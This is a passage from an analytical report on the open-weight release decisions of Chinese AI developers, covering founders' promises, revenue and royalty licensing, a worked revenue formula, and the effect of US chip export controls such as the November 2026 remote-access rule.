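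Liang told the same meeting that he was happy to help Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work. He also said that the lasting differences between AI companies would be cost, timing and user experience. If he is right about timing, a company would be tempted to keep a model that saves it several months of research. Liang may well release such a model anyway, but he has not yet had to make that decision.

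### Promises and later behaviour

Liang's promises have become more cautious. In 2024 the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang answered, without conditions, "We will not change to closed source." In 2026 he said that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models and that its strongest model would *keneng* be open too, a Chinese word that can mean "possibly" or "probably".

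Liang also said that openness does no harm to DeepSeek's business as long as the company is content with a profit of about six times its costs. If it wanted a hundred times, he said, another company could host the same weights and undercut it. He thought the arrangement could last, and he expected margins to fall over time. But whether DeepSeek stays content with that profit depends on its owners, and it now has more of them. In the 2024 interview Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. By May 2026 DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang supplied around 40% of it himself, and the other investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

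One investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of future public shareholders. Liang replied that DeepSeek could do both, and that if technical progress stopped, it could support itself as a listed company by selling API access. He added that DeepSeek was a company and had to survive. This is consistent with his promise, since DeepSeek already sells API access to models that anyone can download. But if DeepSeek goes public, shareholders who care mainly about profit may have a say in whether it keeps that promise.

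DeepSeek has so far done what Liang said it would. It published R1, V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash after the 2024 interview, the last of them after the investor meeting. He also told investors that DeepSeek does not publish a weaker model than the one it runs for its own customers. The same-day release of October's V4.1 Flash update is consistent with that claim. V4.1 Pro will be a better test of what he meant by *keneng*.

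Moonshot AI's promises are narrower and easier to check. According to Scientific American, the company promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, and it met that date or narrowly missed it. It also promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and did. Alibaba likewise kept its August promise about Qwen3.8-Max. These promises are reliable, but each covers a model that the company had already finished and decided to release, so we can infer very little from them about the next one. In November, for example, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

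Alibaba's general policy, announced in April, has been a better guide to its behaviour than its August release. That release was the only exception to the policy and did not signal a change in it.

MiniMax has changed direction on releasing weights more than once. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) reports that the company went public in January 2026 on the strength of its reputation for openness, then launched M2.7 on 18 March without publishing the weights, which it had never done before. TNW's *MiniMax is building China's biggest AI model yet* reports that in July the company was planning to open a much larger model, with 2.7 trillion parameters, and that the weights might appear within the quarter. MiniMax's *New Releases* has since announced H3-Image, an open-weight image generator. This shows that MiniMax still publishes some models, but it is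 not the large language model planned in July. The decision to withhold M2.7's weights is a good reason not to count the July plan as evidence until the larger model's weights are published.

### What breaking a promise would cost

There is a strong case that these promises commit developers to very little. No contract obliges a developer to publish its next model, and nobody outside the company could force it to. A developer could also technically keep its promise by releasing a smaller model, or the same model much later. Liang said in 2024 that open source and published papers "do not cost us anything". If that was true, his promise is weak evidence of what he would do if publishing a model cost DeepSeek billions.

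Companies have not obviously suffered from closing their models. OpenAI became very valuable after it stopped publishing its best models. Qwen was still the most downloaded model family months after Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. Most Qwen users probably wanted the smaller models, which Alibaba kept publishing.

The main reason to think that breaking its promise would hurt DeepSeek is how its staff might react. Liang says he can't simply give orders, because he makes decisions by consensus and his authority depends on it. He recalled that employees cheered in the company chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. People who care that much about cheap access would probably object if DeepSeek withheld its best model, and other laboratories would be glad to hire those who left. Since Liang regards losing his team as the greatest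 risk to the company, he has a selfish reason to keep his word even if his convictions weaken.

Users could also punish a developer for closing its weights, but only while other Chinese developers publish models of similar quality. If DeepSeek closed its flagship, a company that had built its product on open Chinese models could move to Kimi or GLM, and losing such users would hurt a developer that hoped to set a standard. If one developer pulled well ahead, or if they all closed at about the same time, users would have to pay or accept a weaker model.

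Alibaba seems to lose little by keeping a flagship's weights closed, because its smaller models satisfy most users and it never promised more. DeepSeek would risk more, although the risk may be shrinking. Liang told investors that the 2026 funding round had made his team more stable because employees now held valuable stock options. Those employees cheered the price cut, but their options give them a personal stake in higher profits.

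## How a released model earns or loses money

Chinese developers that publish their models' weights also charge customers to use those models. Once the weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access too. A release pays if it attracts enough new business that the developer earns more from a share of the sales than it would from all the sales of a closed model, or if the developer can make the other sellers pay. Until mid-2026, Chinese developers relied on new business. Moonshot and Alibaba have since begun asking the other sellers for money, which could let them afford to publish a flagship model even when it is well ahead of its rivals.

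### Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba earns money from its free models indirectly, because people who build products on them may later rent its computers or pay for its larger models.

Many people use the free models. Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg that by August 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models, others had made more than 300,000 modified versions of them, and downloads had exceeded 3 billion. When Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max that month, it also released a smaller version, with 27 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba says a compressed copy of the smaller version can run on a laptop, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

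It is much harder to tell how many of these users go on to rent computers from Alibaba. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba Cloud's revenue from AI products at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. Free models may have helped, but demand for AI computing was booming everywhere. Jordamøn also cites the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which argued in a report that open models draw in developers and then lock them into Chinese cloud services. "Lock" seems too strong, because someone who has downloaded Qwen can run it on Amazon's machines as well as on Alibaba's, and many companies outside China already use an American cloud. Free weights probably bring Alibaba the most business in China, where it is the leading cloud provider.

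A closed flagship avoids this problem, because anyone who wants to use it has to buy from Alibaba. Jordamøn reports that the company aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year, and that it has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. In March 2026 it raised some cloud storage prices by up to 34%. It also launched Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses that connects to DingTalk, its workplace app with 20 million users. Most companies that buy an AI assistant through DingTalk have no use for the model's weights, so publishing them would do little for Wukong's sales, and it would let competitors build a similar assistant on the same model.

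Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August despite these reasons. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, links the decision to DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, which had shown that open models could win a market of their own. Alibaba also planned to ask major users for a share of their revenue from the model, according to two people quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*. It is unclear how much this brought in before Alibaba closed its next flagship in November. A cloud company has less to gain from such an arrangement than a start-up does, because it would collect only a fraction of the revenue from sales it could have made itself.

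### Start-ups that sell what they also give away

Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have no large cloud business to benefit from free models, so they have to earn money from the models themselves. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Moonshot sells app subscriptions and API access, and its engineers help companies such as Kingsoft Cloud install its models. With Kimi K3, Moonshot also began licensing the model to companies that host it.

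Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. Interconnected, a technology blog, says it attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. After an open release in late 2025, apparently Kimi K2 Thinking, founder Yang Zhilin told employees in an internal letter that overseas revenue had risen almost fourfold and paying subscribers by 170%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue, which is its current rate of repeat sales expressed as a yearly figure, passed $100 million in early March, a month after it released the open model K2.5. That figure reached $300 million in June and about $1 billion by early October, and people familiar with the company expected $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said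 to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

These unaudited figures come from an internal letter and unnamed sources. They can't show how much of the growth came from openness, because each release was a better model than the last and a good closed model would have sold too. But they show that customers will pay Moonshot for a model whose weights are free. One reason, according to analysts quoted in Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, is that few customers are likely to run such a large model themselves. For the first week or two after launch, they can rent it only from Moonshot.

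Moonshot also sells things that people can't download. It offers a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that answers two to three times as fast and costs twice as much, according to The Geek. After the K2.5 launch, some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for guaranteed computing capacity, CnTechPost reports. Similarly, Z.ai sells the closed GLM-5-Turbo, which no host can copy, alongside its open models.

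So far, investors have supplied much more money than customers have. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). That was nearly seven times its annual recurring revenue in June. In early June it was starting its third financing in six months, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). Its valuation rose from $20 billion that spring to about $50 billion in October. Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times in July, and such publicity helps a company raise money even if hosts take many of the resulting sales. An open release can therefore pay for itself by raising the company's valuation before it brings in profits, as long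 as investors believe that profits will follow.

### DeepSeek's wealthy owner

DeepSeek could put off worrying about revenue for longer because so much of its money came from Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund. It charges very little. Fortune (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 at $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable.

DeepSeek's MIT licence lets hosts sell its models without paying it, so the company relies on the low running costs that Liang described to investors. If he is right about those costs, DeepSeek loses few customers by publishing. A start-up with higher costs would risk losing more of them if it did the same.

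Liang's control also means DeepSeek does not have to choose the option that earns the most. But China Money Network reports a valuation of about $74 billion. Investors who buy in at that price will eventually want large profits, even if Liang can ignore them for some years.

### How hosts compete with the developer

A third-party host pays for chips, electricity and staff but not for training the model. The developer has to recover its training costs, so a host with similar running costs can charge less and still make a profit. Competition between hosts also pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

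There was little sign of this when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices on the first day may not last, though a host that owes Moonshot part of its revenue has less room to cut them. In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third lower, at $2 and $10, according to Metro Libre. Competition from hosts or other models may have forced the cut, or Moonshot may have found a cheaper way to run the model.

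Hosts can also harm a developer by running its model badly, which Liang feared would happen to DeepSeek. AI Beat (2026) reports that a significant share of support requests to Moonshot turned out to be about hosts' mistakes. Moonshot responded with Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks whether a host is running Kimi properly.

Not all of the hosts' revenue is a loss to the developer, though. Interconnected points out that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after the K3 launch because it lacked computing capacity, and that some users will not send sensitive data to a Chinese company. The American hosts Fireworks AI and Together AI offer Kimi models to customers who prefer their way of handling data. Moonshot would have earned nothing from many of these customers if it had kept the weights private, and it can gain from them now only if the hosts share their revenue.

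### Licences that make hosts pay

Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very little of hosts. It added only one condition to the standard MIT text, that a company with a large enough product display the model's name.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 goes much further. It applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a language model with control over its inputs, settings or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. All of the group's revenue counts towards the threshold, so Amazon's online shopping sales would count. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

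The licence exempts several groups. Companies of any size can use K3 internally for free, as long as they do not make the model or its outputs available to anyone else. Customers of Moonshot's own service or of its certified partners need no separate agreement. A company does not count as running a Model as a Service business if it only passes requests on to another host, or if its products use the model only for particular features.

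Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro has the same thresholds. If Moonshot also kept K3's wording, a small company owned by a large group would need an agreement even if it earned almost nothing from hosting K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold but also covers AI work assistants, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* takes to include coding assistants. So a large coding company could probably build its product on K3 without asking Moonshot, but would need Alibaba's permission to build it on Qwen3.8-Max. The difference makes sense because Alibaba sells its own work assistant.

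K3's licence doesn't specify what a host must pay, so each host has to negotiate. In August 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' sources in the Business Standard report. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot can't see what happens on a host's machines, so a royalty is worth little unless Moonshot can audit the figures. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft had announced one in July.

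These agreements also make Moonshot more vulnerable to US government restrictions. Interconnected explains that an American host could previously download a Kimi model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot, and it was unclear whether courts would let the government forbid that. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to restrict. The Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and sanctions could forbid Americans to do any business with Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If he did, Moonshot could lose its American royalties while the weights remained public.

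### When releasing a model pays

An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose a developer could sell $100 million of access a year to a closed model. If it published the weights, customers would spend $400 million a year on the model, but 80% of that would go to hosts. The developer would receive $80 million, which is less than it would earn by staying closed. If the hosts also paid it a 10% royalty on their $320 million, its revenue would rise by $32 million to $112 million, which is $12 million more than the closed model would bring in.

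In general, let *m* be total spending after the release as a multiple of what the closed model would have earned, *s* the share of that spending that goes directly to the developer, and *r* the royalty on the rest. The developer's revenue, relative to staying closed, is then

*m* × (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*)).

The release raises revenue if the result is above 1. In the example, the result is 4 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 1.12. The table shows how the result changes with different invented inputs.

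| Invented case | Total spending (*m*) | Developer's share (*s*) | Royalty (*r*) | Revenue relative to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | 4 | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Hosts pay 10% | 4 | 20% | 10% | 1.12 |
| Half the hosts' sales escape the royalty | 4 | 20% | 5% on average | 0.96 |
| Competition halves the price and use stays the same | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Hosts can't match the developer's costs | 1.5 | 80% | 0% | 1.20 |
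| Developer has a clear lead | 2.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Clear lead and a high royalty | 2.5 | 20% | 30% | 1.10 |

The basic example is close to break-even. If total spending rose 3.5 times instead of four, the developer would earn slightly less than with a closed model. The share it keeps matters even more, because increasing it from 20% to 30% would raise the result from 1.12 to 1.48. This is why low running costs are so valuable to DeepSeek. It is closest to the fifth row, so it loses few customers and needs hardly any growth in demand to make up for them.

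A lead over rivals makes a release less attractive mainly by lowering *m*, because customers will pay for the best model anyway and publishing the weights mostly moves existing sales to hosts. But the lead might also help the developer, because hosts would pay a higher royalty for a model they could not replace. At the 30% royalty Moonshot was seeking, the leader in the last row still gains by publishing, though no Chinese developer is known to have collected that much from a large American cloud company.

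The example counts only revenue, so it understates the value of royalties, which are almost all profit because the hosts pay for the computers. If running the model costs the developer half of what it charges, the closed model earns $50 million a year after running costs. After the release, direct sales earn $40 million on the same basis and royalties add $32 million. The total is $72 million, an increase of 44%, although revenue rises by only 12%.

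### The pressure to close

Training costs do not appear in the formula because the developer has already paid them when it decides whether to publish. This weakens ChinaTalk's argument that the need for money will push Chinese laboratories to close their best models. A company that needs money will want whichever option earns more, and for a company without a lead that may well be an open release. ChinaTalk's argument is stronger for a company that must soon pay for its next training run. The extra business from a release may take months to build up and hosts may be slow to pay, so the company may prefer the immediate sales from keeping its model closed.

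Chinese developers also have much less capital than American ones to fund such a wait. ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai but about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. It also thought the Chinese state was very unlikely to spend billions subsidising open models.

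Money has become easier to raise since then. Chinese developers are still poor by American standards, but the stronger ones no longer seem desperate for funding. *Moonshot-Aktie in Sicht* (2026), an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, reports that companies raised $47.5 billion on the Hong Kong stock market from July to September, a record for those months, mainly because of demand for AI deals. China Money Network valued Z.ai at $66 billion in September. Together, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were worth about $190 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's valuation in the spring.

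Stock-market investors could bring a different kind of pressure. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was about 50 times its annual recurring revenue in October, so its investors were paying mostly for future growth. The finanzen.net article suggests that its share price may depend on whether revenue really doubles by December. As long as sales keep growing this fast with open weights, shareholders have little reason to object to releasing them. If growth slowed, withholding the next flagship model's weights would be an obvious way to try to raise revenue.

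Of the two start-ups that have gone public, MiniMax withheld the weights of M2.7 soon afterward, while Z.ai kept publishing the weights of its flagship models. The steep rise in Z.ai's shares suggests that investors did not see open weights as a reason to sell. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, but Z.ai's example shows that a listing does not force a developer to close its models.

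### The pressure to stay open

A closed Chinese model competes with open ones. If a rival publishes a model nearly as good, customers can rent it from the cheapest host, so the closed model's developer can't charge much more. In the invented example, suppose such a rival cuts the closed model's potential revenue from $100 million to $50 million. If the developer publishes the model, total spending on it may also be lower because of the rival, say $300 million rather than $400 million. With the original 20% share and 10% royalty, the developer would then earn $84 million by publishing and $50 million by staying closed. The first Chinese developer to close its flagship therefore takes a risk if the others stay open.

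Alibaba faces this problem now with Qwen4-Max. Potential customers can compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs $10 per million output tokens. Alibaba may be able to accept this competition because it sells the model together with cloud services and workplace software, which Moonshot can't easily match. A start-up that sells only a model would find it harder.

Chinese developers have some protection from American competition at home. OpenAI does not offer its models directly to Chinese users, and ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's estimate that cutting off Chinese usage cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Some of those customers would presumably pay for a closed Chinese model of similar quality. But Chinese developers also compete with one another, and ChinaTalk doubts that AI has made business software any easier to sell in China.

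Foreign customers' distrust of Chinese services also favours releasing weights. It raises *m* in the formula, because a closed model sold only from China would lose wary customers to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The developer may not have to publish the weights to reach customers who distrust it, though. It could provide the weights privately to a few large cloud companies under contract, much as American developers already sell closed models through partners. Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were about an open model, but the same agreements could work for a closed one. If American cloud companies were willing to host Chinese models on these terms, and their government let them, Moonshot could reach many of these customers without letting anyone else download its best model.

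## How chip shortages affect the decision to release

Chinese developers depend on other companies' computers partly because they have too few of their own. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that AI developers need, most of which Nvidia designs. Some observers think the resulting shortage encourages Chinese firms to publish their weights, because outsiders can then run the models on chips the firms don't have. Others expect the shortage to discourage publication, because a firm that pays high prices for scarce chips needs to charge for its best model.

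### Why a shortage could favour open weights

A developer uses the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, so the two jobs compete. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of text, while running the model takes about two. The largest Chinese training runs use around 2×10^25 operations. A run of that size could train a model with 104 billion active weights, as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, on about 32 trillion tokens. The same chips could in theory have processed 96 trillion tokens for customers instead, though the real number would be lower because chips run less efficiently when serving customers than when training.

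Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard to serve users while also training the next models, and connects this to open releases. A developer short of chips has to turn customers away. If it publishes the weights, hosts with their own chips can serve those customers without taking sales the developer could have made.

Suppose we change the previous section's invented example so that the closed model could bring in $100 million a year, but the developer has only enough chips to sell $60 million of access at its current price. If it releases the weights, customers spend $400 million a year on the model. The developer still sells $60 million, and hosts sell the other $340 million. The developer therefore loses no revenue even without royalties, and a 10% royalty on the hosts' sales would add $34 million.

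The example assumes that the developer doesn't change its price. A developer with no close rivals could instead raise its price until demand fell to what its chips could handle. It would lose that option once hosts sold the same model, so even a developer short of chips gives up something by publishing the weights.

Openness may also help Chinese laboratories do more research with the chips they have. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, argues that China's open ecosystem lets its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their limited computing power. But this benefits the laboratories as a group, and a single firm could learn from the others' releases while keeping its own best model private.

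### Why a shortage could favour closed models

ChinaTalk argued the opposite in April 2026, saying that "chips aren't free" and that small open models would not pay for gigawatt data centres. Export controls also raise chip prices. An eight-chip Nvidia H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. A rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, reportedly fetched $2.8 million. In one proposed rental deal, Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Higher prices make it more tempting for developers to close a flagship model for quick revenue.

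The two arguments concern different kinds of shortage. If a firm can get more chips by paying more, extra revenue from a closed model helps it train the next one. If it can't get more chips at any price, extra revenue helps much less, and releasing the weights so that hosts can run the model on their own chips looks more attractive.

The largest Chinese companies seem to be limited more by chip supply than by money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that US rules allow in China, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia may be unable to make three million in 2027 for all its customers combined. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have to worry about both supply and money, so both arguments apply to them.

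### How short of chips the developers are

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both had to limit their services. Moonshot paused new subscriptions on 19 July, after demand came close to the limit of its capacity within 48 hours. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company said in a statement quoted in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot said it would accept new ones in batches as it added chips.

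DeepSeek's limits affected existing users. From 15 November, DeepSeek told users on its app and website that they could not continue long chats that had been inactive for 72 hours because of "insufficient computing power". The model would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long files. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that some users asked DeepSeek to lift the limits and said they would pay for a subscription.

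Both companies publish the weights of their flagship models, which fits the argument that chip shortages encourage companies to release weights. But Moonshot did not speed up the release of K3's weights when it ran short of chips, although other hosts could then have taken some of the load immediately. It had also been publishing weights for a year by then, so this particular shortage can't explain its policy.

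There is also little sign that Moonshot used the shortage to charge more, since it priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3 in October. Users have offered to pay DeepSeek, which suggests that it could raise money through subscriptions without closing its weights.

Estimates of training compute give a broader picture of the shortage. According to ChinaTalk (2026), Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, and as of 20 October it estimated that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26, a level that also appears in China's draft export rules. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 4.6×10^26 for Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in early 2025, about 23 times the figure for the largest Chinese runs.

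These estimates are rough. The same Epoch table lists GLM-4-Plus, an older Z.ai model, with a low-precision figure of 3.6×10^25 operations, which is higher than the supposed Chinese maximum. Operation counts also make Chinese models look weaker than they are. ChinaTalk explains that laboratories short of compute often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of a very large model is active at any time. This saves operations, but the model can still draw on all its weights.

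Spending and data centres show a similar gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese chipmakers can fill only part of the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is expected to produce 1.6 million chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million together, and Cambricon 300,000. It puts total supply at up to 3.5 million chips, including about 1 million made overseas, and demand at far more than 5 million. These figures are simple chip counts, although one chip may do several times the work of another.

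Domestic chips are also better suited to running models than to training large ones. Epoch AI guesses in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese laboratories often use them to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones, the first and most demanding stage of training. Z.ai trained its GLM-Image model entirely on domestic chips, but it has only 16 billion parameters. More Huawei chips would therefore help developers serve customers before they helped them train flagship models. If so, growing Chinese chip production would weaken the case for letting outside hosts serve the models. But in November DeepSeek was still limiting its service, even though it ran V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips.

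Beijing's import restrictions cause part of the shortage. The US government reviews applications to export H200 chips to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing is withholding approval for large imports, that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong, and that only small quantities have entered mainland China in recent months.

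### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Renting seemed to be a way around this, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, for time on them.

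Many Chinese developers have rented chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware, and ByteDance and Alibaba have pursued similar long leases. Moonshot and MiniMax also rent abroad. Even before the government acted, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers.

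BIS released an interim final rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later and applies while the public comments on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to have a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. This includes indirect access through an intermediary. BIS will judge applications case by case.

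A significant volume means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s exceed the limit. Physically or digitally linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a job over several small sites.

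A cluster at the limit is far too small to train a flagship model. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit operations, 758 H100s would take about two years to perform the 2×10^25 operations of the largest Chinese training runs. They would be more useful for serving a model to users. Their combined memory could hold about 21 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per weight, and each copy could answer many users at once, which might support a modest business but not a worldwide one.

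The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, although companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do.

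The new remote-access restriction doesn't cover the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, so ByteDance can still rent chips above the limit to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to run a large language model. National Law Review notes that the restriction also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

A court might overturn parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which it wouldn't have needed if it already had those powers. It now says its 2023 rules already banned some of these rentals, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

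### Serving customers abroad under the rule

The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to serve foreign customers themselves. Before it came out, Moonshot was discussing renting 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to answer users' requests. If they were B200s, 8,000 would be 24 times the limit. Moonshot could still serve foreign customers from China, but chips are scarce there.

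An independent host that has no contract with the developer should be fairly safe under this rule, which restricts computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies. An American or European host that downloads Kimi and sells access to its own customers is using its computers for itself and them. BIS might take a different view of a host that Moonshot had hired to run its service, and a host with a royalty agreement could fall somewhere between the two.

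Publishing weights has therefore become more useful for reaching foreign customers. Developers can still make private deals with foreign cloud companies, but those deals are more exposed to US restrictions.

The rule could also mean that developers have new models to release less often. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. If it lost all of that access, Moonshot would expect the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

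Z.ai is also late with GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later, but it can't explain the whole delay because it was only days old when Z.ai missed its date. One source partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing success in preventing distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers.

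Slower development might make developers wait longer before publishing their weights. A company that launches a flagship every six months soon has a newer model to sell, so other companies hosting the weights can take only a few months of business from each model. If it launches one a year, it depends on each model's revenue for twice as long. Moonshot might then think it sensible to wait three months before publishing, although it waited only 12 days with K3.1 Pro.

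### Whether firms with more chips are more closed

If a shortage of chips encourages open releases, firms with plenty of chips should be less likely to release their weights. At first sight, this seems to be true. ByteDance and Alibaba can lease computing power on a scale that start-ups can't match, and Alibaba also makes its own chips. ByteDance keeps all its leading models closed, and Alibaba keeps most of its largest ones closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and publish the weights of their flagship models.

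But the same firms differ in other ways that could explain the pattern just as well. Alibaba and ByteDance already have hundreds of millions of users and don't need an open release to get noticed. Alibaba can also sell a closed model along with its cloud services. DeepSeek's founder, who runs the company, believes in openness. With so few firms, a simple comparison can't separate these causes from chip supply.

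Some cases don't fit the pattern. MiniMax depends on rented computing power and still withheld the weights of M2.7. Xiaomi is a large company with other sources of income, yet it publishes its models' weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November, and there is no evidence that it had far more chips by then. Competition with Kimi K3 is a better explanation for the August release.

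Watching what one firm does when its chip supply changes would be more informative. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and then publishes K4's weights on launch day, that would support the idea that shortages favour openness. If it keeps K4 closed and raises its price, the need for money was probably stronger. A large new supply of chips would test the idea in reverse, because Moonshot would have less reason to share sales with hosts if it could serve every customer itself. Both tests would be imperfect, since China's own export rules and the barriers to distillation may change at the same time.

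### Looser and tighter controls

Looser American export controls would probably make the best Chinese models stronger but the release of their weights somewhat less certain. With more chips, Moonshot could serve many more foreign customers itself, so each sale by another company hosting its models would be more likely to replace one of Moonshot's own. Cheaper chips would reduce developers' need for money, which favours openness, but a developer with enough chips to train a leading model would also have a more valuable product to protect. The size of the effect also depends on Beijing, which is holding back H200s that American rules already allow.

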